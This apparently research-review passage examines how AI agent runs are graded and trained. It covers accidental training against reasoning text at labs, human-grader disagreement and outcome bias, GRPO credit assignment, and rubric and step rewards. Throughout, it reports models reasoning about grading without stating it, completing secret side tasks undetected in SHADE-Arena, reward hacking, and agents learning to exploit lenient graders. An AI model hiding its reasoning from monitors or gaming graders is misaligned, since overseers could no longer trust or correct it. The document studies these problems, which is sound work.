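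The two sides disagree mainly about what it means when bad plans disappear from the text. Suppose an agent writes a plan to cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs before such training and in 10 afterwards. It may be cheating less, or it may only be writing about it less. Developers can tell which by counting something that doesn't depend on the text, such as how often the agent alters a test file. Without such a measure, they can't tell whether the training worked, and they have also made the text weaker evidence for the next investigation.

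This matters less in mathematics, where a grader can check whether each step follows from the previous one. An agent's reasoning text contains both checkable statements and intentions, and the intentions are most of what a safety monitor looks for. One such intention is to please the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 reasoned at significant rates about being graded and didn't always write this down. Rewarding good-looking text would discourage models from writing the sentences that let researchers notice such reasoning.

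### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's stated policy is not to train against monitoring of its models' reasoning text. In the April 2026 report, it disclosed two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained the model to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and it selected some of these using filters with access to the reasoning. A technical error also exposed reasoning text to the reward code in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks, and in some cases the text reached preference models, which score outputs according to learned preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem.

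The problem later turned out to affect more models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, quotes revised estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning text: 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. Anthropic also said it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

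It isn't clear how much harm the leaks did. One sign comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being detected. In runs with long reasoning text, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also more capable than those models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the leaks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now thinks the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, but sees no evidence that the reasoning text became less faithful.

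In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety organisation Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the error. This is right for a leak in 8 percent of episodes, which a sample of that size would miss less than once in a thousand tries. But it would miss a leak in 0.2 percent of episodes about four times in five. Redwood also suggests a test that developers can automate, which is to change only the reasoning text of a run and see whether the reward changes. This directly tests the inequality above.

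OpenAI has also accidentally graded reasoning text during training, after Redwood Research had praised it for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected its ability to monitor the affected models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

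The harm from such accidents also depends on how much a company relies on the reasoning text. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report depends much less on this ability.

### Three policies

| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
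| Hide the text from all graders | False claims in it can't mislead a grader or earn reward | Graders reject more good runs and miss stated bad intentions |
| Show it for evaluation only | Evaluators can use the agent's reasons and intentions | False claims can still mislead them, and developers have to keep these grades out of training |
| Show it and reward it | Training can discourage bad plans before the agent acts on them | The agent learns what scores well, so the text becomes weaker evidence |

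Hiding an agent's reasoning from graders may protect it less than one would expect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that accidentally grading the reasoning isn't the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of it than OpenAI's. He thinks the models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their visible output, so rewards for the output also shape the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model can also inherit habits by imitating transcripts from older models. Hiding the reasoning also gives a training grader only a partial view of the run.

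Developers who want to use the agent's reasoning only for evaluation need two separate graders. One sets the training reward from the actions and observations, while the other reads the reasoning and reports to people. Those people may still act on the reports. For instance, when Anthropic's monitors find reward hacking, the company says it fixes the faulty reward or environment that allowed it. But the separation fails if developers train the agent to imitate runs that the second grader passed, because the agent then learns to copy the reasoning in those runs. It also weakens if they try many training setups and keep whichever gets the best reports.

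For agent runs, the evidence favours this middle policy. Rewarding the reasoning text is easiest to justify when a grader can check every rewarded statement, as with steps in a mathematical proof. When the text states intentions, the reward depends on whether the grader accepts them as true, and the fixed-actions experiment shows how easily graders accept false claims.

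## What do human graders weigh when they judge a long run?

Researchers test model graders against human labels, so anything people tend to overlook or reward in a run affects how accurate the model graders appear. People also disagree with each other, more about some questions than others.

### What people see and what they answer

Most studies of agent runs ask people for a verdict, as Lù and colleagues did for AgentRewardBench. Their experts could visit the website when the screenshots weren't enough, and discussed ambiguous runs until they settled on a label.

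Rosset and colleagues asked for a score as well. Browserbase's annotators graded 106 of the runs in CUAVerifierBench, the labelled set published with the Universal Verifier. After practising on 10 runs with known answers, the annotators received the task, the run and a rubric with the scores left blank. They judged the outcome and the process separately as success or failure, and filled in the rubric to give a process score. At least two people graded nearly every run, and a third broke ties.

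A third method is to ask graders which of two runs is better. This works well for clips of a second or two, like the ones Christiano and colleagues used, but it is slow for long runs. To compare two runs of 47 screenshots each, a grader would have to look through 94 images to give one answer.

### How often people agree

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that act on a user's photos and screenshots, provides the clearest evidence on agreement. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs as pass or fail without seeing the model grader's verdicts. They had the same information as the grader, including each task's criteria and a record of what the agent had changed in the database. The table compares their agreement with that in the other two studies.

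| Study | What people judged | Agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Success | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| Lù and colleagues | Success | 89.3% | About 0.78 (estimate) |
| Rosset and colleagues | Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Process, score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

The estimate for Lù and colleagues covers only one agent on one benchmark. It assumes that both experts passed about 42 percent of the runs, which is the experts' pass rate for that agent.

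Browserbase's annotators had a harder job in some ways, because the runs they graded took place on live websites and they had no database record of what the agent had changed. But the studies also differed in their tasks, instructions and annotators, so the table can't show which difference mattered most.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. Part of the disagreement comes from turning scores into verdicts. Two annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average, and if one gives a run 0.7 and the other gives it 0.9, their verdicts differ because the threshold is 0.8. The yes-or-no question about process had no threshold, but people still agreed on it less than on outcome. With only 103 runs in this comparison, each kappa has a standard error of nearly 0.09, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.57 could be chance. If the gap is real, it's a problem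 for whole-run grading, because graders read the whole path to judge process, and people agree less about process than about outcome.

### After seeing the model's analysis

After seeing the Universal Verifier's analysis, Browserbase's annotators changed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. They also changed 25 process judgments, all but one towards the verifier's judgment.

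The annotators may have missed real failures the first time. One of them described several such cases. In one, an agent asked to list Brooklyn's neighbourhood maps found the list but never gave it to the user. In another, an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions set the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. The annotator could check these mistakes against the run without relying on the verifier's judgment.

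In a third, less clear case, an agent listed services at some UPS pickup points that sounded normal for UPS but appeared in none of the screenshots. The annotator had relied on background knowledge to accept them. The services may well have existed, so failing this run meant adopting the verifier's stricter standard of evidence as well as noticing the gap in the screenshots.

The annotators may instead have deferred to the machine. Examples chosen by one person can't rule this out. The study had no group that reread the runs without the analysis, and no group that received a wrong analysis, as the model graders did in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

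The direction of the changes doesn't help much, because the verifier was stricter than the annotators from the start. The published error rates imply that the annotators had passed about 18 runs that the verifier failed and had failed only about 4 that it passed, so most attempts to persuade them were attempts to change a verdict from success to failure.

However, the annotators still disagreed about the outcome of 18 runs afterwards, compared with 21 before. They would nearly always have agreed if they had simply copied the verifier. Disagreements about process stayed at 28. Raw agreement on outcome rose to 82.5 percent, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The figures imply that the share of success verdicts dropped from about 39 to 25 percent, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

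A better test would ask annotators to point to the screenshot or missing answer that justifies each change. That would distinguish the Porsche case from the UPS services case, and both from changes based only on the verifier's verdict.

Ma and colleagues' experts also passed more runs than the study's default grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The majority of experts passed 44 of the 100 runs, and Claude passed 34. The experts passed 12 runs that Claude failed, and the reverse happened in only 2. The experts labelled the runs blind, so deference can't have affected their labels, but they may have missed failures in some of the 12. People aren't always more lenient than models, since an open model, Qwen 3.5, passed 51 of the same runs.

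### When the ending changes the grade

The Browserbase annotator admitted to giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". In those cases, a good-looking path made the result seem better than it was. Psychologists have studied the opposite mistake, called outcome bias, in which a good result makes the decision behind it seem better.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They saw the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with other cases in between.

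Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the success higher in 44 percent of comparisons and the failure higher in 9 percent. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The table gives the average ratings in both studies.

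| Who decided | Study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the 2023 study, the difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both are large by psychology's usual standards, though they come from a single case.

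One possible explanation is that people suspect the physician of knowing something they don't. Baron and Hershey tested this with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more. On a scale from −30 to 30, people still rated the decision to take a bet about 10 points higher when it won. They also rated the decision to decline a bet about 5 points lower when it would have won.

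Telling graders to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes shouldn't count, yet those seven still showed outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias among the 44 participants who said outcomes shouldn't count, with a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Most of their participants thought the outcome *should* count, so grading conduct alone may seem wrong to many graders.

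In the refund example, a grader who knows that the customer in run 3 got no money may give the agent a lower mark for process, even though only the payment service failed. The same grader could mark run 2 too high because the skipped check did no harm. If outcome bias affects grades of agent runs, the process grade partly repeats the outcome grade, and developers learn less about the agent's conduct than they think. The experiments used one-paragraph descriptions of single decisions, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in a run of fifty steps.

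Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the point of view of the person who made the decision. For an agent run, a grader could score each stage before seeing the next one. This would take longer, and the grader would sometimes miss mistakes that only become visible later.

### When the ending is fair evidence

The result is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind about the path. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. In their experiments, the judge knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the result added nothing. If the judge lacks some of those facts, the result can help fill them in.

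Suppose a grader receives a shortened transcript that doesn't show whether the agent checked eligibility. Agents skip the check in 20 percent of runs. They pay a wrong refund in 40 percent of the runs where they skip it and 5 percent of the runs where they don't. If the grader then learns that the refund was wrong, the probability that the agent skipped the check is

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.67

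The grader is right to become suspicious, since the wrong refund raises the probability that the agent skipped the check from 20 to 67 percent. But if the full transcript shows the agent making the check, the refund is no longer evidence that the agent skipped it. It's still a reason to look for another mistake, such as a misread policy. Graders thus have more reason to use the result when they can see less of the run.

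Graders can also use results to correct their idea of what is risky. One failed payment is weak evidence of whether the agent should have used that payment service, but thirty failures in a hundred runs are a reason to mark down the next agent that relies on it without a backup.

### Rewards or regret

Comparisons raise a similar problem. When a person prefers one run to another, a developer has to interpret that preference before using it to learn a reward function, which assigns a reward to each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two interpretations.

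The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100 percent.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to *regret*, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available:

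regret = sum over all steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. The best action has zero regret. The model predicts a preference by applying the logistic function to B's regret minus A's.

Suppose an agent must choose once between a safe option that earns 0 and a gamble with an equal chance of earning 9 or losing 10. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so the safe option is better.

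| Run | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe option | 0 | 0 |
| Gambles and wins | 9 | 0.5 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | 0.5 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will almost certainly prefer the winning gamble to the safe run. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the safe run 62 percent of the time. It rates the two gambles as equally bad because the agent made the same decision in both. The two models make identical predictions when complete runs start in the same situation and involve no chance.

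Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by having them play a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination, paying for each move and avoiding sheep. The players then compared pairs of short clips. The 50 people who passed checks on their understanding and attention gave 1,812 preferences. The regret model predicted these better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret thus assigned people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57 percent, while partial return assigned 54 percent and guessing 50 percent. Even the regret model leaves most of the variation in these choices unexplained.

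The van's moves also involved no chance. The models differed only because the sum of rewards within a clip leaves out whether the clip starts or ends in a good or bad position, such as close to the destination or next to a sheep. The data therefore show that people care where a clip leaves the agent, but they don't show that people ignore luck. Baron and Hershey's roulette bets suggest that people don't ignore it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

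A developer who assumes the wrong preference model may misread the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's preferences reflect regret but the developer assumes they reflect partial return. The learned "reward" is then an estimate of how each action compares with the best one available. Partial return is still attractive, partly because it is simpler to learn from, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. Calculating regret also requires an estimate of how well the agent could have done.

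Human graders face the same difficulty. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true when people have less expertise. Someone grading a fifty-step run in unfamiliar business software may not know that a better route existed, and may have to judge the run mostly by how it ended.

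## How does one score teach an agent that took many steps?

A language-model agent writes its actions as text, so training it means making some text more likely and other text less likely. A single grade may cover a run of fifty actions, so the training method needs a rule for how much credit or blame each action gets. In recent work, the agent usually attempts the same task several times, and every action in a run gets the same credit or blame, based on how that run's grade compares with the others.

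### Comparing runs of the same task

This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task, often eight, and each attempt gets a score R. GRPO converts the scores into advantages, which measure how far each run was above or below the rest of its group. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, write the advantage of run i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

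with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose four runs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.6, and the average squared distance from it is 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Run | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

Training then makes the agent's text in runs 1 to 3 more likely and its text in run 4 less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A cap on each update keeps the agent from changing too much at once.

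The advantages depend only on relative differences between scores in the same group. Halving every score, or subtracting 0.05 from each, would leave them unchanged. If all four runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. But if three runs score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the higher-scoring run gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Fine-grained scores therefore give GRPO more differences to learn from, but even a meaningless difference can produce a full-strength update.

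Every step in a run gets that run's advantage. If the agent in run 1 looked up the same order twice, training encourages the second lookup as strongly as the step that solved the task. If run 4 began with an excellent search, training discourages the search.

Only repetition across many runs can correct this. Suppose the needless lookup lowers a run's score by 0.05 on average, while everything else about the runs gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.3. The lookup then lowers the advantage by about 0.17, against random variation with a standard deviation of about 1. It would take nearly 300 runs with the lookup and as many without it before that difference reached twice its standard error. If the agent makes the lookup in *every* run, repetition doesn't help, because the advantages in each group add up to zero and there are no runs without the lookup for comparison.

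### Working out what each step was worth

GRPO doesn't estimate the value of individual steps. Efroni and colleagues showed that an algorithm can, provided the score is a sum of hidden step values. A single total can't be split into its parts, but several overlapping totals sometimes can. Suppose there are three possible steps, a, b and c, and three runs that each contain two of them:

a + b = 1.0
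a + c = 0.4
b + c = 0.6

Adding all three lines counts each step twice and gives 2.0, so a + b + c = 1.0. Subtracting each line from that total gives c = 0, b = 0.6 and a = 0.4. This shows that step c adds nothing to the score, even though no step was scored on its own.

Real scores are noisy, so the equations rarely agree exactly. Least squares deals with this by choosing the step values r that come closest to reproducing all the scores:

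minimise over r: Σₖ (dₖ · r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖²

Here Vₖ is the score of run k, and dₖ counts how often the agent took each action in each situation during that run. The last term keeps the estimates small where there is little data.

With this estimator, the agent's total shortfall against the best possible behaviour grows with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the average shortfall per run. The guarantee also weakens as the number of situations and actions increases, which is a serious limit for a desktop agent that rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

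The runs also have to combine the steps in different ways. If a and b always occur together, the scores show only their sum. The algorithms in the paper are designed to try behaviour whose value is still uncertain. A simpler approach, which GRPO builds on, makes whole runs more or less likely according to their totals. Efroni and colleagues warn that if good behaviour is hard to find, the number of runs this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if success requires the right choice between two options at each of 20 steps, an agent that guesses will succeed about once in a million runs.

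Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied an even weaker signal, a single label of good or bad for each run. They assume a logistic model, in which the function that earlier predicted preferences gives the chance of a good label:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ))

The list φ describes the run in numbers the learner can compute, and w holds their unknown weights, so w · φ is a weighted sum. The learner estimates w from past labels and favours behaviour that could plausibly turn out well. Its total shortfall again grows with the square root of the number of runs.

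In this model, a step no longer has a fixed effect on the chance of a good label. Raising the total from 0 to 1 increases that chance from 50 to 73 percent, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only three percentage points. The best next action can therefore depend on how well the run has gone so far, which makes it harder to compute. Chatterji and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm only under further assumptions, including that φ is a sum over steps.

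### When a score isn't a sum

Graders often respond to combinations of steps, which the additive model can't represent. In the refund example, suppose a grader gives 1.0 to a run with an eligibility check and a refund, 0.5 to a refund without the check, 0.1 to a check without a refund, and 0 to a run with neither. If the four kinds of run are equally common and the penalty term is negligible, least squares values the check at 0.23 and the refund at 0.63. The model therefore scores a refund without the check at 0.63 instead of 0.5, and the correct procedure, a check and a refund, at 0.87 instead of 1.0. More data wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the model's additive form.

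The additive model still works if the grader adds a fixed bonus for a good ending, because the bonus can be counted as part of the last step's value. It fails if a good ending also makes the grader think better of the earlier steps, as it did for people in the outcome-bias experiments, because those steps then have no fixed values to recover.

The logistic model is more flexible here because φ can describe the whole run, with entries such as "checked eligibility before refunding". But someone has to choose the entries in advance, and the model can't represent a grader that responds to something else, such as a confident tone. Both theories also assume that errors average out. If a grader always accepts a certain kind of invented promise, the algorithm will learn that such promises are valuable.

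GRPO needs none of these assumptions. It pushes the agent toward whatever scores well, for whatever reason. This makes the method general, but its signal about each step is slow and noisy.

### Putting the path into the reward

Developers have tried to improve the signal by including the agent's conduct in the run's score. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that fix software bugs. Tests alone give the same reward to an agent that goes straight to the fault and one that wanders through the code first. So one model writes a rubric for each bug, covering the relevant files, the kind of edit to expect, orderly work and a reasonable number of steps. A second model reads the finished run and rates it from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The rubric score s is the weighted sum of these ratings. The paper calls the second model a process reward model, but in reinforcement learning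 it supplies one number per run.

They compared rewards with and without the rubric on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The table shows the percentage of issues each agent resolved.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on tests only | Trained on tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

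Compared with training on tests alone, adding the rubric raised the two models' scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points, or 12 to 14 more issues solved, and the agents used about 10 percent less text per issue. But training on tests alone made the smaller model slightly worse, so the full method improved on its starting point by only 1.1 points. The experiment supports adding a rubric to tests, but doesn't show how well a rubric would work alone.

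Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, replaced the tests altogether. Their grader, a 9-billion-parameter model, rates a desktop run on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a run score. The grader also puts each step into one of nine classes. A step that completes a sub-goal earns 0.15, a neutral step earns 0, and a harmful wrong action or a false claim of completion loses 0.15. The reward is

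reward = run score + 2 × average step score

Averaging stops an agent from collecting extra reward by taking more steps, but it also reduces the penalty for each mistake in a longer run. Replacing a neutral step with a wrong action lowers the reward by 0.06 in a run of 5 steps but only 0.02 in a run of 15. GRPO then applies the combined reward to every step, so it reinforces even the wrong actions in a high-scoring run.

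Wan and colleagues trained two small agents on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. On test tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge passed the benchmark's own check 29.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 26.5 percent for agents trained on the check itself. The difference has a standard error of 1.15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is surprising, because in the phone-agent study described earlier, the benchmark's own check trained a better agent than any grader did. One possible reason is that each OSWorld agent practised on only 12 to 24 tasks. The agents trained on the check did best on those tasks, and may have learned too much that was specific to them. SeekJudge also depended partly on the check, because its statistical model learned from about 1,000 runs that the check had labelled. Wan and colleagues used a version without those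 runs in only one setting, where SeekJudge still came out ahead, by 36.5 to 30.4 percent.

They tested the parts of the reward with one agent on presentation software.

| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's check, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous run score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous run score and step average | 38.8% |

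The continuous score did no better than a pass-or-fail score. Adding the step average gained 5.2 points, but this is weak evidence that it helps. Repeated training runs vary by about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of nearly 3.

A third design rewards the agent for being economical. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that practised on hundreds of real phones. A model counts the sub-goals a task needs and how many the agent reached, and the run's reward is

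reward = ½ × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + ½ × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

On a task with four sub-goals, an agent that reaches three of them in four steps earns ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875, while an agent that reaches all four in ten steps earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.70. The incomplete run scores higher, although the lab's own benchmark gives no credit for a partly finished task. Taken literally, the formula gives 2.0 to an agent that stops after one step with nothing done, so the training code presumably caps the second term.

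The agent's success rate on the easier of the lab's two benchmarks nevertheless rose from 74.9 to 82.0 percent with live practice. It fell to 73.9 percent when the lab applied reinforcement learning to stored runs instead. This is evidence for live practice, but it doesn't show whether equal weights helped or hurt, because none of the lab's experiments varied the weighting.

### Ranking every success above every failure

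ProCredit's reward can't produce that reversal. Ma and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, where programs check separate facts about the final state, such as whether an alarm is set to the right time. A run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, plus half the fraction of checks it passed. A successful run passes every check, so it scores 1.5, while a failed run can't score more than 0.5. The gap is at least 1 whatever weight the developer gives the checks, because a successful run always gets full credit for them.

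SWE-TRACE gets the same ordering by giving passing and failing runs separate ranges. With γ as a setting between ½ and 1, the rewards are

failing run: (1 − γ) × s
passing run: γ + (1 − γ) × s

If γ is 0.7, failures earn between 0 and 0.3 and passes earn between 0.7 and 1, so every pass earns more than every failure, whatever their rubric scores. BlueLM-GUI's reward could also have this property. With its second term capped at 1, a bonus of 0.5 for finishing the task would be enough.

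The condition prevents a neat failure from scoring higher than a clumsy success on the same task, but an agent that succeeds more often can still have a lower average score. Under ProCredit's score, an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.45. An agent that never succeeds but always passes 95 percent of the checks averages 0.475, so training could favor the second agent. Ma and colleagues prove that the agent with the highest success rate gets the highest average score only where some way of acting always succeeds.

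GRPO's rescaling also removes the separation when all runs in a group have the same outcome. If four passing runs have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, SWE-TRACE compresses them into the top of its range, but GRPO spreads them out again. Their advantages are the same as in the first table, so training strongly discourages the fourth run even though its code passed the tests.

A poor definition of success also produces a poor ranking. In the refund example, grading only the final state would rank run 2, where the agent skipped the eligibility check, above run 3, where a careful agent hit an outage and reported it honestly.

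### Giving credit to single steps

Ma and colleagues also tested whether including progress in the run's score is enough. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks that agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Success only | Progress added to the run's score | Progress also credited to each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
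| 9 billion | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Adding progress to the score gave no consistent gain. The larger improvement came from rerunning the checks after every turn (one action and the environment's response) and adding a second advantage for each turn. This advantage depends on the run's success and the progress made from that turn onward, so a turn that passes a new check gets more credit than the turn after it.

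In one example, an agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. It moves the alarm, switches off one of the others, and then declares the task complete. The run fails and at least one other run in its group succeeds, so all its turns get negative credit. Moving the alarm gets −0.69 and declaring the task complete too early gets −1.02, whereas plain GRPO would have given both turns the same credit.

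SeekJudge tried something similar and found no consistent benefit. Adding each step's own score to its reward changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across the six combinations of agent and task group. The quality of the step scores may explain why the results differ from ProCredit's. ProCredit measures progress with programs, whereas SeekJudge uses a grader that found only a third of the harmful steps in Wan and colleagues' human-labelled test set, and more than half of the steps it flagged were not harmful.

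BlueLM-GUI also uses a grader for individual steps, rating each one +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was useless but harmless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. vivo AI Lab rescales these ratings within each run and adds them to the run's advantage. Suppose the best run in a group has an advantage of 1.0 and contains nine necessary steps and one bad one. The rescaled ratings are 0.33 for each necessary step and −3.0 for the bad one, so their total advantages are 1.33 and −2.0. Training discourages the bad step even though it occurred in the best run. If the grader was wrong about that step, training discourages a good action just as strongly.

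### What a wrong pass does to training

A false positive changes the advantages of every run in its group. The table shows pass-or-fail grading of four runs.

| Situation | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only run 1 succeeded, and the grader is right | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Only run 1 succeeded, but the grader also passes run 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| No run succeeded, but the grader passes run 2 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

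In the second row, training encourages a failed run as much as the successful one. The third row is worse, because correct grades would have been four zeros, which would have left the agent unchanged. Instead, the run that wrongly passed gets the largest advantage that pass-or-fail grades can produce in a group of four.

This will happen often on hard tasks. Even the strict Universal Verifier wrongly passed 8 percent of failed runs in one test. If such errors were independent, about half of all groups of eight failed runs would contain at least one false pass.

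Grading a successful run as a failure also does more harm in reinforcement learning than in imitation training, where it only removes a good run from the training data. In GRPO, if two of four runs succeed and the grader wrongly fails one of them, that run's advantage falls from 1.00 to −0.58, so training makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did in that run.

Random grading mistakes mostly slow training down, because real successes still score higher on average over many groups. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to produce the behaviour that causes them. Wan and colleagues looked for this by scoring every practice run of one of their agents with both the grader and OSWorld's check. The table shows how many percentage points each of the two pass rates rose over 75 training steps, for SeekJudge and two older graders.

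| Grader used as the reward | Rise in the grader's pass rate | Rise in the check's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Most of the improvement that CUAJudge reported did not show up in the check's results. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the check's at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. A grader that looks strict on an untrained agent's runs can therefore become lenient as the agent learns what the grader accepts, and precision measured before training won't reveal this. Some of the gap may come from errors in the check. On another benchmark, a person re-examined 71 runs where a strong grader and the rule-based check disagreed, and agreed with the grader on 48.

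A more careful grader can reduce the problem. vivo AI Lab at first asked for one overall judgment per run and let a run pass if it met any one of several conditions. Mistaken high scores kept reinforcing the behaviour in those runs. The lab switched to a list of specific conditions that all had to hold, tied each one to a particular screenshot, and graded every run five times. The trained agent's success rate on the harder benchmark rose from 72.5 to 77.4 percent, a gain of about seven of its 150 tasks. The lab changed the conditions and the number of gradings together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

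## Does reading the path remove the incentive to exploit the result?

An agent trained on a grader's scores can learn to score well without doing the task, as happened with CUAJudge. Supporters of process supervision hope to prevent this by rewarding how the agent works rather than the result. A whole-run grader also reads the agent's work, so it may offer the same protection, depending on when it judges each step and how training uses that judgment.

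### Four advantages of supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the safety case for process-based systems in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, an organisation that worked on AI for literature reviews. Ought defines a process-based system as one in which people can understand how the task breaks down into parts and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry about systems trained on results, because no measure of results fully captures what people want. If tampering with a sensor is an easier way to raise the score than doing the work, enough training will teach such a system to tamper.

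One way to train a business adviser is to reward decisions that led to high returns, which favours whatever looks good in hindsight. Another is to copy decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after careful evaluation. Paul Christiano proposed something similar to the second method in 2014 with "approval-directed" agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly.

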